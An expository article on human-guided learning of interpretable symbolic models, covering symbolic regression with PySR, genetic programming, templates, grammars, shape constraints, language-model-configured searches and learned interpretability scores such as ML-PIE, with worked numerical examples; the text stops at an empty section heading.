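# Human-guided learning of interpretable symbolic models

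## Symbolic models and the three points at which people can guide their learning

A symbolic model is written in explicit symbols that a person can read in full and compute by hand. It may be a formula, a list of rules, a decision tree, a logic program (a set of if-then statements about relations between things) or a short computer program. Computers can learn such models from data, and people can guide the learning by setting the model's form in advance, comparing or editing candidates while the learning runs, giving instructions in plain language, or checking the result. They usually do so to make the model more interpretable, meaning easier for people to understand. Whether guidance improves interpretability is an empirical question.

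### Four small models and a black box

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, obtained this formula for the life of lithium-ion batteries:

log₁₀(N) = 3.208 − 9.535·d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

N is the number of charge cycles a battery lasts, and d is the largest downward shift in its discharge curve between the 10th and the 100th cycle, in ampere-hours. With a calculator, a reader can calculate a predicted life of about 1,290 cycles for d = 0.02 and about 330 for d = 0.1. The reader can also see that the line bends at d = 0.0411, with a slope of −14.0 before the bend and −5.1 after it. On 40 batteries held back for testing, the formula accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of battery life.

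A rule list is a series of tests to try in order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; failing that, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, if the person has more than three. In all other cases it predicts no arrest. A decision tree could make the same predictions through branching questions. Its first question might be whether the person has more than three prior offences: "yes" leads straight to a prediction of arrest, and "no" leads to questions about age. A short program can also handle input of varying length, as in this invented example, which counts arrests in the last five years:

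```
def high_risk(arrest_years, this_year):
    recent = [y for y in arrest_years if this_year - y <= 5]
    return len(recent) > 3
```

The opposite of a symbolic model is a black box. Rudin uses the term for functions that are either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or kept secret by their owners. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret. It takes more than 130 inputs, has error rates similar to those of the short CORELS list on the Broward County data, and would probably be readable if its owner published it. Publishing a large neural network would help much less, because its parts have no meaning that a person can read directly. For learning, the relevant black boxes are those too complicated to comprehend.

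Many researchers keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reviews prominent methods for doing this. One of them, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. Rudin objects that such an explanation is a second model. If it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Since it does not, it is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

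A symbolic model is its own explanation, so this problem does not arise. But Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable black box describes only the model, because checking faithfulness and reliability does not test how the phenomenon itself works. Part of that argument still applies to formulas. The battery equation gives an exact way to calculate a prediction, but its good fit does not prove that batteries age by a process with a bend at 0.0411.

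### Symbolic regression on a small data set

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and fits its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the documentation for the widely used open-source program PySR, includes an example small enough to follow by hand. The data set has 100 rows, five input columns (x0 to x4), and an output computed from y = 2.5382·cos(x3) + x0² − 0.5. The program receives only the numbers and a list of permitted operations: addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential and 1/x.

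Each formula that the program tries is a candidate. It stores the candidate as an expression tree, with operations at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. The tree for x0·x0 + cos(x3) looks like this:

```
        +
      /   \
     ×     cos
    / \      |
  x0   x0    x3
```

It has six nodes, so its size is six. To find its error, take a row where x0 = 2 and x3 = 0. The true output is 6.038 and the candidate gives 5, a miss of 1.038. The mean squared error squares the miss in every row and averages the results:

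error = (1/n) · Σ (predicted − actual)²

This candidate's error over the 100 rows is 1.368. Adding an adjustable constant in front of the cosine gives x0·x0 + c·cos(x3). This structure, with its constant left open, is called a skeleton. A numerical routine can adjust c until the error stops falling, which happens at c = 2.457, where the error is 0.246. The fitted value differs from the true 2.5382 because the skeleton has no term for the −0.5, and adjusting c partly compensates for the missing term.

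At the end of the run the program prints six candidates:

| Size | Candidate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.432 | 42.354 |
| 3 | x0·x0 | 3.437 |
| 5 | x0·x0 − 0.281 | 3.358 |
| 6 | x0·x0 + cos(x3) | 1.368 |
| 8 | x0·x0 + 2.457·cos(x3) | 0.246 |
| 10 | x0·x0 + 2.538·(cos(x3) − 0.197) | 0.000 |

These candidates form a trade-off front, or Pareto front, meaning that no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate than any of them. A seven-node formula with an error of 2 would be off the front because the six-node formula is both simpler and more accurate. Going from three nodes to five barely reduces the error, while going from six to eight removes most of the remaining error.

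Size is used here as an interpretability proxy, a computable stand-in for how easily people understand a model. It is the simplest such proxy, and a crude one. The last formula in the table is correct, because 2.538 × 0.197 is 0.5, but the reader has to multiply out the bracket to see it. The version with −0.5 written plainly also has ten nodes, so node count does not distinguish the two. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes an alternative that multiplies an operation's weight by the summed complexity of its arguments. If sine and cosine have a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1, sin(sin(x)) scores 9 and sin(x) + cos(x) scores 6, although the nested formula has only three nodes and the sum has five. Aldeia finds no agreement in the field on which measure to use.

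Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, doubts that one measure of complexity could suit everybody. The dilogarithm, a special function, looks ordinary to a particle physicist but very odd to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore counts nodes by default but lets users set their own weights.

### One generation of genetic programming

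The number of possible formulas grows so fast with the number of variables and operations that a program can try them all only if the formulas are very small. PySR, like many competing programs, uses genetic programming, a search that keeps a population of candidate formulas, recombines and alters them, and retains the better ones. Cranmer's default settings start the search with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as 3.2 + x1.

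1. *Evaluation and selection.* The program draws 12 candidates at random and computes their errors, with a surcharge for sizes that have lately been common in the population. It picks the best of the 12 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it sets that one aside and repeats the draw among the rest.
2. *Variation.* It copies the winner and makes a random change, called a mutation: it alters a constant, swaps one operation for another, inserts a node, or replaces a branch with a single variable or constant. Inserting a cosine turns x0·x0 + x3 into x0·x0 + cos(x3). About once in a hundred rounds it instead takes two winners and exchanges branches between them, which is called crossover.
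3. *Checking.* It discards a mutation that breaks a limit the user has set. It may also discard one that raises the error. The search alternates between lenient phases, in which such mutations often survive and keep the population varied, and strict phases, which narrow it towards the best candidates.
4. *Survival.* The new candidate replaces the oldest member of the population. Replacing the weakest would seem more natural, but replacing the oldest keeps the population from settling too early on one form.

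After many such rounds, PySR simplifies the formulas by algebra, fits their constants and copies some good candidates from one population to another. It simplifies only occasionally because a useless expression can mutate into a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y. Throughout the run, PySR records the most accurate candidate of each size and builds the trade-off front from that record.

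Other learners use a neural network trained on many artificial formulas to build a formula one symbol at a time. Still others have a language model write the formula's skeleton and use a numerical routine to fit the constants.

### Symbolic but unreadable

None of this ensures that a person can read what comes out. Aldeia describes how formulas tend to swell during the search, picking up redundant terms that do little or nothing for accuracy. A formula with hundreds of terms is still symbolic, and few people could make sense of it. Decision trees have the same trouble: Rudin notes that older methods, which add conditions one by one, may use 200 where five would be as accurate. CORELS avoids this by minimising a sum:

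fraction of training cases misclassified + λ · size

With λ = 0.01, a further rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

Even a short formula can be hard to interpret. In PySR's demonstration, nobody knows what x0 and x3 stand for, so a reader can calculate the formula's outputs but not explain what they mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes between simulatability and decomposability. Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input in reasonable time. Decomposability requires each input, constant and intermediate calculation to have its own meaning.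 Lipton concludes that, in terms of simulatability, linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, since a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Simulatability can differ between a whole model and a single prediction. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,024 endpoints, too many to hold in mind, but any one prediction takes only ten answers. In a decomposable model, a part can mislead even when its meaning seems clear. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

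Both properties can be tested with readers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. Billa and colleagues class decision trees and symbolic regression as simulatable, but they apply the label to a family of models and did not question readers. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, treat correct prediction by the user as necessary but not sufficient. They also require that the model's variables mean what the user means by them, and that its form be one the user can reason with.

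A reader's stated preference shows which model looks clearer to them, and it is easy enough to collect that a learning algorithm can build a personal interpretability score from it. But a reader may like a formula because it looks familiar and still miscalculate with it, so experiments on understanding need tasks with right and wrong answers.

### Before, during and after the search

Steering is any human action, other than supplying the ordinary training data, that changes which model the learner produces. People can steer at three points, and they provide and receive different things at each.

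Before the search, the person supplies a vocabulary and limits. In PySR these include the permitted operations, the maximum size, the definition of error and bans on particular combinations, such as a sine inside a sine. An astrophysicist can add a function that is common in astrophysics but rare elsewhere. The person sees no candidates at this point, but every later one is guaranteed to obey the limits. A mistake at this stage can be hard to notice. If the user in the demonstration had left out both sine and cosine, the program would still have printed a front, but the right formula would not have been on it.

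During the search, the person can respond to candidates while they are still changing. PySR already supports the simplest form of this by printing formulas as it runs and letting the user stop once one looks satisfactory. *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a much closer collaboration, in which domain experts interact repeatedly with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, while the formula is being developed. Human attention limits this guidance, because even PySR's small demonstration involves hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations, and a person can look at only a handful of the results.

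After the search, the person chooses among the finished candidates, audits them (checks for errors, implausible behaviour or unwanted dependence on an input) and perhaps corrects them. The choice is unavoidable when the search returns a trade-off front. *Machine Learning-Based Analytical Expressions for Gray-Body Factors* (2025), which applies PySR to black-hole physics, notes that the program returns formulas of several complexities and that someone has to decide which to use. PySR marks a default, which the user can override.

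An audit can also lead the person to start again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Accuracy improved more when the team interpreted the results of models that people could already read, found faults in the data, and reprocessed it.

Xie and colleagues offer some evidence on where guidance helps, though their guide was a language model. They separated three decisions: where to search, which formulas to generate and which to keep. On 74 physics equations and seven harder problems, they got the best overall balance when the language model set only the variables, operations and depth of the search, and numerical tests determined which formulas to keep. When the language model also chose which formulas to keep, accuracy on the 74 equations fell slightly and results varied more from run to run.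 When it wrote the formulas itself, it did well on familiar scientific forms but failed badly on unusual ones. The comparison measured accuracy, complexity, stability and cost, and involved no human readers. A scientist choosing from a trade-off front may also have reasons, such as a known mechanism, that a numerical test leaves out.

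## Setting the form in advance with templates, grammars and constraints

Scientists who know something about a mechanism can fix part of the model before the search starts. They may know that one input acts independently of the others, that two quantities have different units and cannot be added, or only that the output should rise with temperature. The more they know, the more tightly they can constrain the form.

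### Templates for formulas

A template is a partly written model whose gaps the learner must fill. A PySR user might write

y = f(x1, x2) + g(x3)

and leave the program to find f and g. SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine on which PySR runs, then lets f contain only x1 and x2, and g only x3. It compares the value of the whole right-hand side with the data, so f and g have to fit together. The template expresses a belief that x3 makes its own contribution to y, whatever the values of x1 and x2.

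A small case shows how much this narrows the search. Allow the operators + and ×, three variables, no constants and exactly three operations. An expression tree with three such operations has four leaves and one of five shapes. Each operation can be + or ×, and each leaf can be any of the three variables, which gives

5 × 2³ × 3⁴ = 3,240 trees.

The + in the template uses one operation, so f and g share the other two. If f takes both, there are 2 × 2² × 2³ = 64 possibilities for f, and g can only be x3. If each takes one, there are 8 × 2 = 16 combinations. If g takes both, there are 2 × 8 = 16. That leaves 96 trees, about one in 34 of those possible without the template. With five operations, there are 979,776 trees without the template and 9,728 with it, about one in 100. These figures count x1 + x2 and x2 + x1 separately, so merging equivalent formulas would reduce both totals.

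Templates can carry more specific knowledge than this. The documentation of SymbolicRegression.jl gives the example f(x1, x2) + g(x2) − g(x3), in which the same unknown function g must apply to both x2 and x3. PySR's *Toy Examples with Code* shows how to search for one formula, such as α·sin(x1) + β, with different constants for each category of data. A template can also contain a derivative. If the user asks for an f whose derivative matches 1/(x²√(x² − 1)), a successful search returns the integral, √(x² − 1)/x.

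### Templates for rules and programs

Inductive logic programming learns logic programs from examples and background facts. Its rule templates, often called metarules, fix the shape of a rule and leave the relations open. A common one is the chain:

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B)

The template P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B) means that P holds between A and B if Q holds between A and some C, and R holds between that C and B. Suppose the learner has to define "grandparent" from facts that record who is whose mother or father. Q and R can each be "mother" or "father", which gives four possible rules, and together these rules define "grandparent".

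The same template cannot define "sibling" from those facts. Siblings share a parent C, so the rule needs mother(C, A), with C in first place, but the template allows only Q(A, C). If the user adds the relation "child of", the rule fits the template, because A is a child of C and C is the mother of B. (Strictly, the rule also needs a condition that A and B are different people.) What a template can express therefore depends on the relations available.

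For programs, the equivalent is a sketch, which is a program with a hole in it. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, used sketches to learn controllers for characters in 14 computer games. One sketch looks like this:

```
(if empty (if amAttacker (goto target) HOLE) use)
```

When "empty" is true, an attacker goes to the target and any other character does whatever fills the hole. When "empty" is false, the character performs the action "use". The hole must contain an action, so a search program tries only expressions of that type, runs each completed program in the game and returns the best-scoring ones. The sketch's writer can also ban pointless expressions, such as a second test of amAttacker inside the hole, where the answer is already known. These bans improved the results in eight of the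 games and made no difference in the other six.

In this system, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code) wrote the sketches. With 20 minutes per game, the agent working alone averaged 0.76, on a scale where exhaustive search without sketches scores 1.00. The agent's sketches combined with search averaged 1.23. This combination tested less than a tenth as many programs as the exhaustive search, about 171,000 per game against nearly two million.

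### Grammars and the experts who revise them

A grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines which expressions the learner may build. Unlike a template, which fixes one outline, a grammar can permit many outlines and still exclude nonsense. Grammars are usually written in Backus-Naur form, with a symbol to the left of the sign ::= and its permitted replacements to the right, separated by vertical bars. The learner starts from the first symbol and keeps replacing symbols until only operations and variables remain.

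Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant (2022), in *Interactive Feature Extraction using Implicit Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote such grammars for formulas that describe flows in the French electricity grid. These are four lines of their example, with the probability of each replacement on the right:

```
<expr> ::= <p> | <s>                               0.5, 0.5
<p>    ::= <p>-<p> | <p>+<p> | abs(<p>) | <p_var>  0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5
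<p2>   ::= <p>*<p> | square(<p>)                   0.2, 0.8
<s>    ::= sqrt(<p2>+<q2>) | <s>+<s>               0.8, 0.2
```

Here p is active power, which does useful work; q is reactive power, which flows back and forth; and s is apparent power, which combines the two. Two further lines treat q the same way as p. To build a formula, the learner might replace expr by s, then s by sqrt(p2 + q2). It would then replace each square by square(p) or square(q) and insert a measured variable for each. The result is √(P² + Q²), the textbook formula for apparent power. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives 0.064, so about one random draw in 16 has this form. The high probability of choosing a variable also keeps the formulas short.

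The grammar is supposed to make it impossible to add active to reactive power, but an error in one rule is enough to allow it. The published example lists `<q>+<p>` among the replacements for q. This is presumably a misprint, but a program running that grammar would build the forbidden sums.

Crochepierre and colleagues also built a web platform that lets an expert steer the search. They applied it to power lines in the French Alps, with 828 possible input variables. Before a run, the expert edits the grammar. By default, the program pauses every ten generations and shows the ten best formulas and ten others drawn at random. The expert can type in a formula, compare its score, insert it into the population, and raise or lower the permitted complexity. After the run, the expert inspects the final formulas and revises the grammar's rules or their probabilities for the next run. Crochepierre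 and colleagues list grammar updates during a run among their contributions, but in the interface they describe, the expert edits the grammar between runs.

Crochepierre and colleagues compared a single interactive run with 40 runs without an expert on one difficult power line. The score combined correlation with a bonus for small size. Several of the unaided runs stopped improving after about 50 generations, while the interactive run led from the 60th and was still improving after the 70th. This is weak evidence, because one run may have been lucky, and it is unclear whether the grammar, the inserted formulas or the complexity setting made the difference. The researchers did not run a larger user study because experts' time was too expensive.

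People can also guide a search by ranking the formulas a grammar produces, giving part of a formula to a learner such as the reinforcement-learning system Sym-Q, or building a known equation into a neural network.

### Limits on nesting, units and shape

Some knowledge can be expressed as a ban on particular combinations of functions. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Singularities in Feynman Integrals via Machine Learning*, used PySR on integrals that physicists need for predicting particle collisions. They knew from theory that the formulas contain only logarithms and sometimes square roots, and that the square roots occur only inside the logarithms, so they limited nesting accordingly. In one case the program found a formula with an error of 5.7 × 10⁻²⁹, which matches the precision of the data. The method recovered the complete set of building blocks for most families of integrals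 with up to four external momenta, but missed some in the most complicated families. These results do not show how much the nesting limit contributed.

Checks on physical units work similarly. In one of PySR's examples, the data contain two masses M and m, the distance r between them and the resulting gravitational force. The user declares the units of each, and PySR adds a penalty of 100,000 to the error of any formula whose units do not match. Crochepierre and colleagues object that a penalty only discourages inconsistent formulas, whereas a grammar can exclude them.

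Another weakness of PySR's check is that it allows constants to have any units. Its documentation gives "force = M × 2.6353·10⁻²²" as an example of a consistent formula, where the constant has the units of acceleration, but this formula omits the second mass and the distance. The user can require constants to have no units, but that would also exclude Newton's law, because the gravitational constant G has units and is not among the inputs. To allow the law, the user would have to add G to the inputs, which means already knowing that it belongs there.

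Engineers often know less than this, perhaps only that friction should fall as temperature rises. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, turned such expectations into conditions on a formula and its derivatives. "Rises with x1" becomes

∂f/∂x1 ≥ 0 for all inputs within stated ranges.

Checking this at a sample of points could miss a violation between them. They therefore used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x1 lies between 1 and 3 and x2 between 2 and 6, then x1 + x2 lies between 3 and 9. The program differentiates each candidate and uses the input ranges to calculate bounds on the derivative. Their genetic programming algorithm gives any candidate that might break the condition the worst possible error, equal to that of a constant prediction.

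The bounds are safe but often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it varied separately. For x between 1 and 3, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. This can lead the program to reject good formulas. For example, x³ − x² rises throughout the same range, because its derivative, 3x² − 2x, lies between 1 and 21. Interval arithmetic puts 3x² between 3 and 27 and 2x between 2 and 6, which gives bounds of −3 and 25 for the derivative. Because the lower bound is negative, the program would discard the formula.

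Kronberger and colleagues tested the method on 19 problems with known formulas, each with and without noise, and on four sets of real measurements. With constraints, the algorithms usually found formulas that behaved as expected, which they rarely did otherwise except on the easiest problems. But the constraints generally increased the error on test data. Plain genetic programming did better without them on 27 of the 42 data sets, and a version that also fits constants did better without them on 32. For static friction, the constraints raised the second version's median error from 5.4% to 7.8% of the variance. They also made both versions take about five times as long to run.

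Kronberger and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suspected the wide bounds, slower convergence and a loss of variety in the population. The constraints did improve predictions outside the range of the data, where unconstrained friction formulas often gave extreme values. The test error could not reflect that improvement because the friction test points came from the same region as the training points.

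### Language models that set the form

Writing a good template takes expertise and usually several attempts. Several groups have recently used language models for this. *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes KeplerAgent, a system in which a language model first examines the data with code and plots, and can also call a tool that looks for symmetries in systems of differential equations. The model then configures a search program such as PySR. For example, if x3 seems to have a separate effect, it can give PySR the template f(x1, x2) + g(x3), and if the data oscillate, it can try sin(f(x)).

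They tested it on 111 physics equations, rearranged so that a language model could not simply recall them. The comparison included PySR with fixed settings and LLM-SR, in which the language model writes the skeletons itself.

| Method | Correct formulas | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| PySR, fixed settings | 37.8% | 2,440 s |
| LLM-SR | 31.5% | 2,118 s |
| KeplerAgent, one run | 35.1% | 238 s |
| KeplerAgent, best of three runs | 42.3% | 698 s |

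One run of KeplerAgent recovered slightly fewer formulas than PySR in about a tenth of the time. The template probably contributed to the shorter time, but KeplerAgent also chose the other settings and typically ran far fewer iterations than the PySR baseline, which used a long list of operators. On a second test, with 20 differential equations, KeplerAgent recovered 75% and PySR 40% in about the same time. With noisy data, the figures were 45% and 15%.

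*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human user's role further. A language model chooses PySR's variables, operators, nesting limits and starting guesses, and an automatic procedure rewrites the model's instructions for choosing them. Averaged over three language models, the system scored 61% on a benchmark of synthetic scientific equations at a tolerance of 1%, about 45% higher in relative terms than the next-best method. Starting guesses are an older idea. Kronberger and colleagues cite 2009 work by Schmidt and Lipson, who found that a search converged faster when they seeded it with approximate solutions, and fastest when they used fragments of those solutions as building blocks.

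In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts statements about the problem, such as that extreme temperatures or acidity inhibit the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. Human experts compare the drafts with patterns in the data and discard the doubtful ones. The language model then turns the rest into small programs that check each candidate formula. The penalty for failing a check starts small and grows during the search, because strict constraints can cut off exploration too soon.

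Few experiments vary only what the language model is told. *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes one that ran LLM-SR on a single benchmark problem for 100 rounds with each of three amounts of background information. Basic statistics about the data helped considerably. However, the experiment used anonymous variable names and removed the physical background, so it is better evidence about statistical hints than about scientific guidance, and a single problem is weak support for a general rule.

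The comparison in *LLM-SRBench* (2025) does involve scientific knowledge. Language-model methods received descriptions of the variables and the scientific context, while PySR received only numbers. The language-model methods had their largest advantage on problems that require specialist knowledge, but the two sides also used different search methods. In the table above, PySR with generous settings beat LLM-SR on one part of the same benchmark. The language-model methods in that table used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer model might reverse the order. Roy, Dey and Mallick (2026) add in *VaSST* that such methods can be very sensitive to prompt design and model choice, which makes any single comparison harder to generalise.

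### What is lost when no person chose the form

People who write a template know which part of the final formula they assumed. If they wrote f(x1, x2) + g(x3), they will not report the separate effect of x3 as a discovery. Someone who receives only the finished formula from an automated system cannot tell which part was assumed. They would also need the template and the reason for it, which might be a known mechanism, a pattern in a plot or a similar equation in the language model's training data. Yang and colleagues warn that users may mistake automatically discovered equations for the truth.

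A person can also decide that a problem is unusual, whereas language models tend towards what is familiar. Xie and colleagues blamed this tendency for their formula-writing model's failures on unusual equations, such as one for bacterial growth. The model had forced the data into well-known but incorrect forms.

The same bias can arise without a language model. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Language of Expression*, collected formulas from 10,000 papers in each of several scientific fields and counted which symbols occur together. Their learner favours combinations common in the relevant field and excludes those that never occur there. They report faster convergence and higher accuracy. But the learner could not find a law that needs a combination new to the field, even though no individual would have decided to exclude that law.

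### How a wrong form can hide behind a good fit

If a template is wrong, no amount of searching inside it can find the true formula. The fit may still be excellent. Suppose the truth is y = x1·x3, that both variables range evenly and independently from 9 to 11 in the data, and that the user has chosen the template f(x1, x2) + g(x3). The template does not allow x1 and x3 to be multiplied together. It does allow

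y = 10·x1 + 10·x3 − 100

which differs from the truth by exactly (x1 − 10)·(x3 − 10). That is never more than 1, while y itself is around 100. The formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in y, and test data from the same range would confirm this. At x1 = x3 = 20, however, it predicts 300 and the truth is 400.

The user can notice the problem from the errors, which are positive when both variables lie on the same side of 10 and negative otherwise, but noise in the measurements could easily hide this pattern. Data from a wider range would expose the problem at once. The user can also run the search again without the template. Here that would produce x1·x3, which is both simpler and more accurate than anything the template allows.

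Most published tests avoid cases where the constraints might be wrong. For their 19 problems with known formulas, Kronberger and colleagues derived the constraints from the formulas, so the constraints were always correct. Xiao and colleagues prove that their checks give a tighter bound on the error for new data, but the proof assumes that the true formula passes the checks, and nobody can be sure of that with real data. Of the symbolic regression algorithms that Kronberger and colleagues ran on the friction measurements, the most accurate was unconstrained. Its formulas predicted that static friction would rise slightly with pressure, while the specialists expected it to fall. The error figures alone are not enough to tell whether the formulas or the specialists' expectation was wrong.

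Gumin and colleagues found that the language used in their program search was too restrictive for one game. A neural network learned to circle a button while pressing it rapidly, and scored 157. The program search discovered the same tactic, but its language did not allow characters to press the button as often, and its best program scored 24. They could see the gap only because they had also trained a neural network on the same games.

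### Evidence on readability

The experiments above measured error, recovery of known formulas, game scores, running time and size. They support the claim that a well-chosen template can save search time, but the results for shape constraints show that other kinds of guidance can slow a search. The experiments did not test whether readers could predict an output or explain a formula, so they don't show whether guidance makes the results easier to understand.

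Templates should make formulas easier to understand. With f(x1, x2) + g(x3), a reader can study g on its own, for instance by plotting it as a single curve, and be sure that x1 and x2 do not alter its shape. That brings the formula closer to Lipton's decomposability, in which each part has its own meaning. But this only helps if the template is right. In the example of x1·x3, the wrong template turned a formula with three nodes into one with nine, and made the two variables appear to act separately when they do not.

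Constraints on behaviour do even less to ensure readability. Among the methods that obeyed Kronberger and colleagues' shape constraints, a form of polynomial regression had the best test errors, but some of its models had more than a thousand terms. Liu and colleagues had to simplify PySR's raw output before they could read off the building blocks they wanted, although every candidate obeyed the nesting limit.

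Fixing the form can even make the printed result misleading. PySR's documentation includes a workaround for users who want one polynomial divided by another. A custom error function splits each candidate at its top operation and divides the left part by the right, whatever that operation is. In the documented run, the program printed a formula equivalent to

(2 − x1·x0²) − (−1 − x2²)

after rounding. The minus sign between the brackets actually stands for division. With all three variables equal to 1, a reader who takes the formula at face value gets 3, while the fitted model gives −0.5.

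## Learning a user's idea of readability from comparisons

Even after a user fixes the form of the formulas, the search still needs a measure of which permitted formulas are easier to read. Most programs count nodes. A program can instead learn the measure from people, either once from a survey or separately for each user during the search.

### A score fitted to survey answers

The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, which tested simulatability and decomposability, drew 334 respondents, who answered eight questions each. The researchers merged the 2,672 answers into 73 data points and fitted a linear score, φ, to them:

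φ = 79.1 − 0.2·ℓ − 0.5·n_o − 3.4·n_na − 4.5·n_c

A higher score means an easier formula. ℓ is the number of nodes and n_o is the number of operations. The third term counts the operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as sines and logarithms. The last term, n_c, is the length of the longest chain of such operations applied directly to one another.

Adding "+ x2" to a formula therefore lowers its score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Putting a logarithm around a variable lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if it also lengthens the longest chain. φ ranks sin(x) + cos(x) 3.6 points above sin(sin(x)). The weighted measure that Aldeia describes puts them in the same order, but φ's weights come from people's answers.

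The researchers then replaced size with φ as the second objective of genetic programming, alongside accuracy. On 13 regression problems, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those found by minimising size, at comparable points on the trade-off front. This comparison does not show whether anybody understood the formulas better.

φ has two obvious gaps. It takes no account of constants, of how many different variables appear or of what they stand for. It also gives every user the same score, when an engineer who works with logarithms daily may hardly notice one.

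### How ML-PIE turns clicks into a score

*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) presents ML-PIE, a system that learns to score how interpretable formulas are to one user at a time. While genetic programming runs, a web page repeatedly shows the user two formulas from the search, and the user clicks on the one that seems more interpretable. The search continues while the user decides. A run takes about ten minutes and evolves a population of 256 formulas over 50 generations, with each formula limited to 25 nodes.

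The system describes each formula by six features. Four are the ones in φ, and the other two are the number of constants and the number of different variables. The paper's picture of the interface shows this pair:

A: x0³ − ln|max(x16, x4/(x18·x9) + x13)|·x6 + x12 − x4

B: (ln|x12| + x4)·x4

| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 19 | 6 |
| Operations | 10 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 3 | 1 |
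| Longest chain of these | 2 | 1 |
| Constants | 0 | 0 |
| Different variables | 8 | 2 |

A small neural network, with three layers of 100 units, converts the six numbers into a score ψ between −1 and 1. The search then minimizes the error while maximizing ψ, and returns a trade-off front between the two. The formulas remain symbolic, but the score that guides the search comes from a black box, so a user cannot look up why one formula scored higher than another.

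The network learns by reducing a loss after each click:

loss = l·(ψ1 − ψ2)

The label l is −1 if the user picked the first formula and +1 if the user picked the second. The loss is positive when the network ranks the two formulas in the wrong order and negative when it ranks them in the right order.

An invented example with a much simpler score shows what one update does. Let

ψ = a·(nodes) + b·(non-arithmetic operations), with a = −0.01 and b = 0.15.

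This score wrongly rises with each logarithm or similar operation. It gives formula A −0.19 + 0.45 = 0.26 and formula B −0.06 + 0.15 = 0.09. The user clicks on B, so l = +1 and the loss is 0.17. The loss rises by 13 for each unit of a (19 nodes against 6) and by 2 for each unit of b (three such operations against one). With ML-PIE's learning rate of 0.001, the update subtracts 0.013 from a and 0.002 from b, which become −0.023 and 0.148. Formula A now scores 0.007 and B scores 0.010, which matches the user's choice, and the loss is −0.003. The real network updates thousands of weights in the same way, and part of each step carries over into the next.

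The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a single value of ψ has no meaning. This does little harm, because the search algorithm mostly needs to know which formula ranks higher. Learning from comparisons also spares the user from rating formulas out of ten. Virgolin and colleagues used φ to simulate the user and found that their network learned the ranking faster than one trained on numerical ratings. They allowed their network twice as many answers, reasoning that a click takes less effort than choosing a number.

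### The first answers and the choice of pairs

An untrained network would give formulas random scores, and these would guide the search until the user had given enough feedback. Virgolin and colleagues therefore first train the network on the φ scores of 100 random formulas. They stop when the network's uncertainty starts to fall, usually after three to six passes through the formulas, so that the network can still learn user preferences that differ from φ.

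To measure uncertainty, the system computes each score ten times, each time with a random quarter of the network's hidden units switched off. It uses the average of the ten results as ψ and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. If the ten results for a formula are close together, an answer about it would probably change little, so the system shows the user the formulas with the largest spread. In the simulated test, the network learned faster from these formulas than from random pairs.

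### Sixty-one students and a blind comparison

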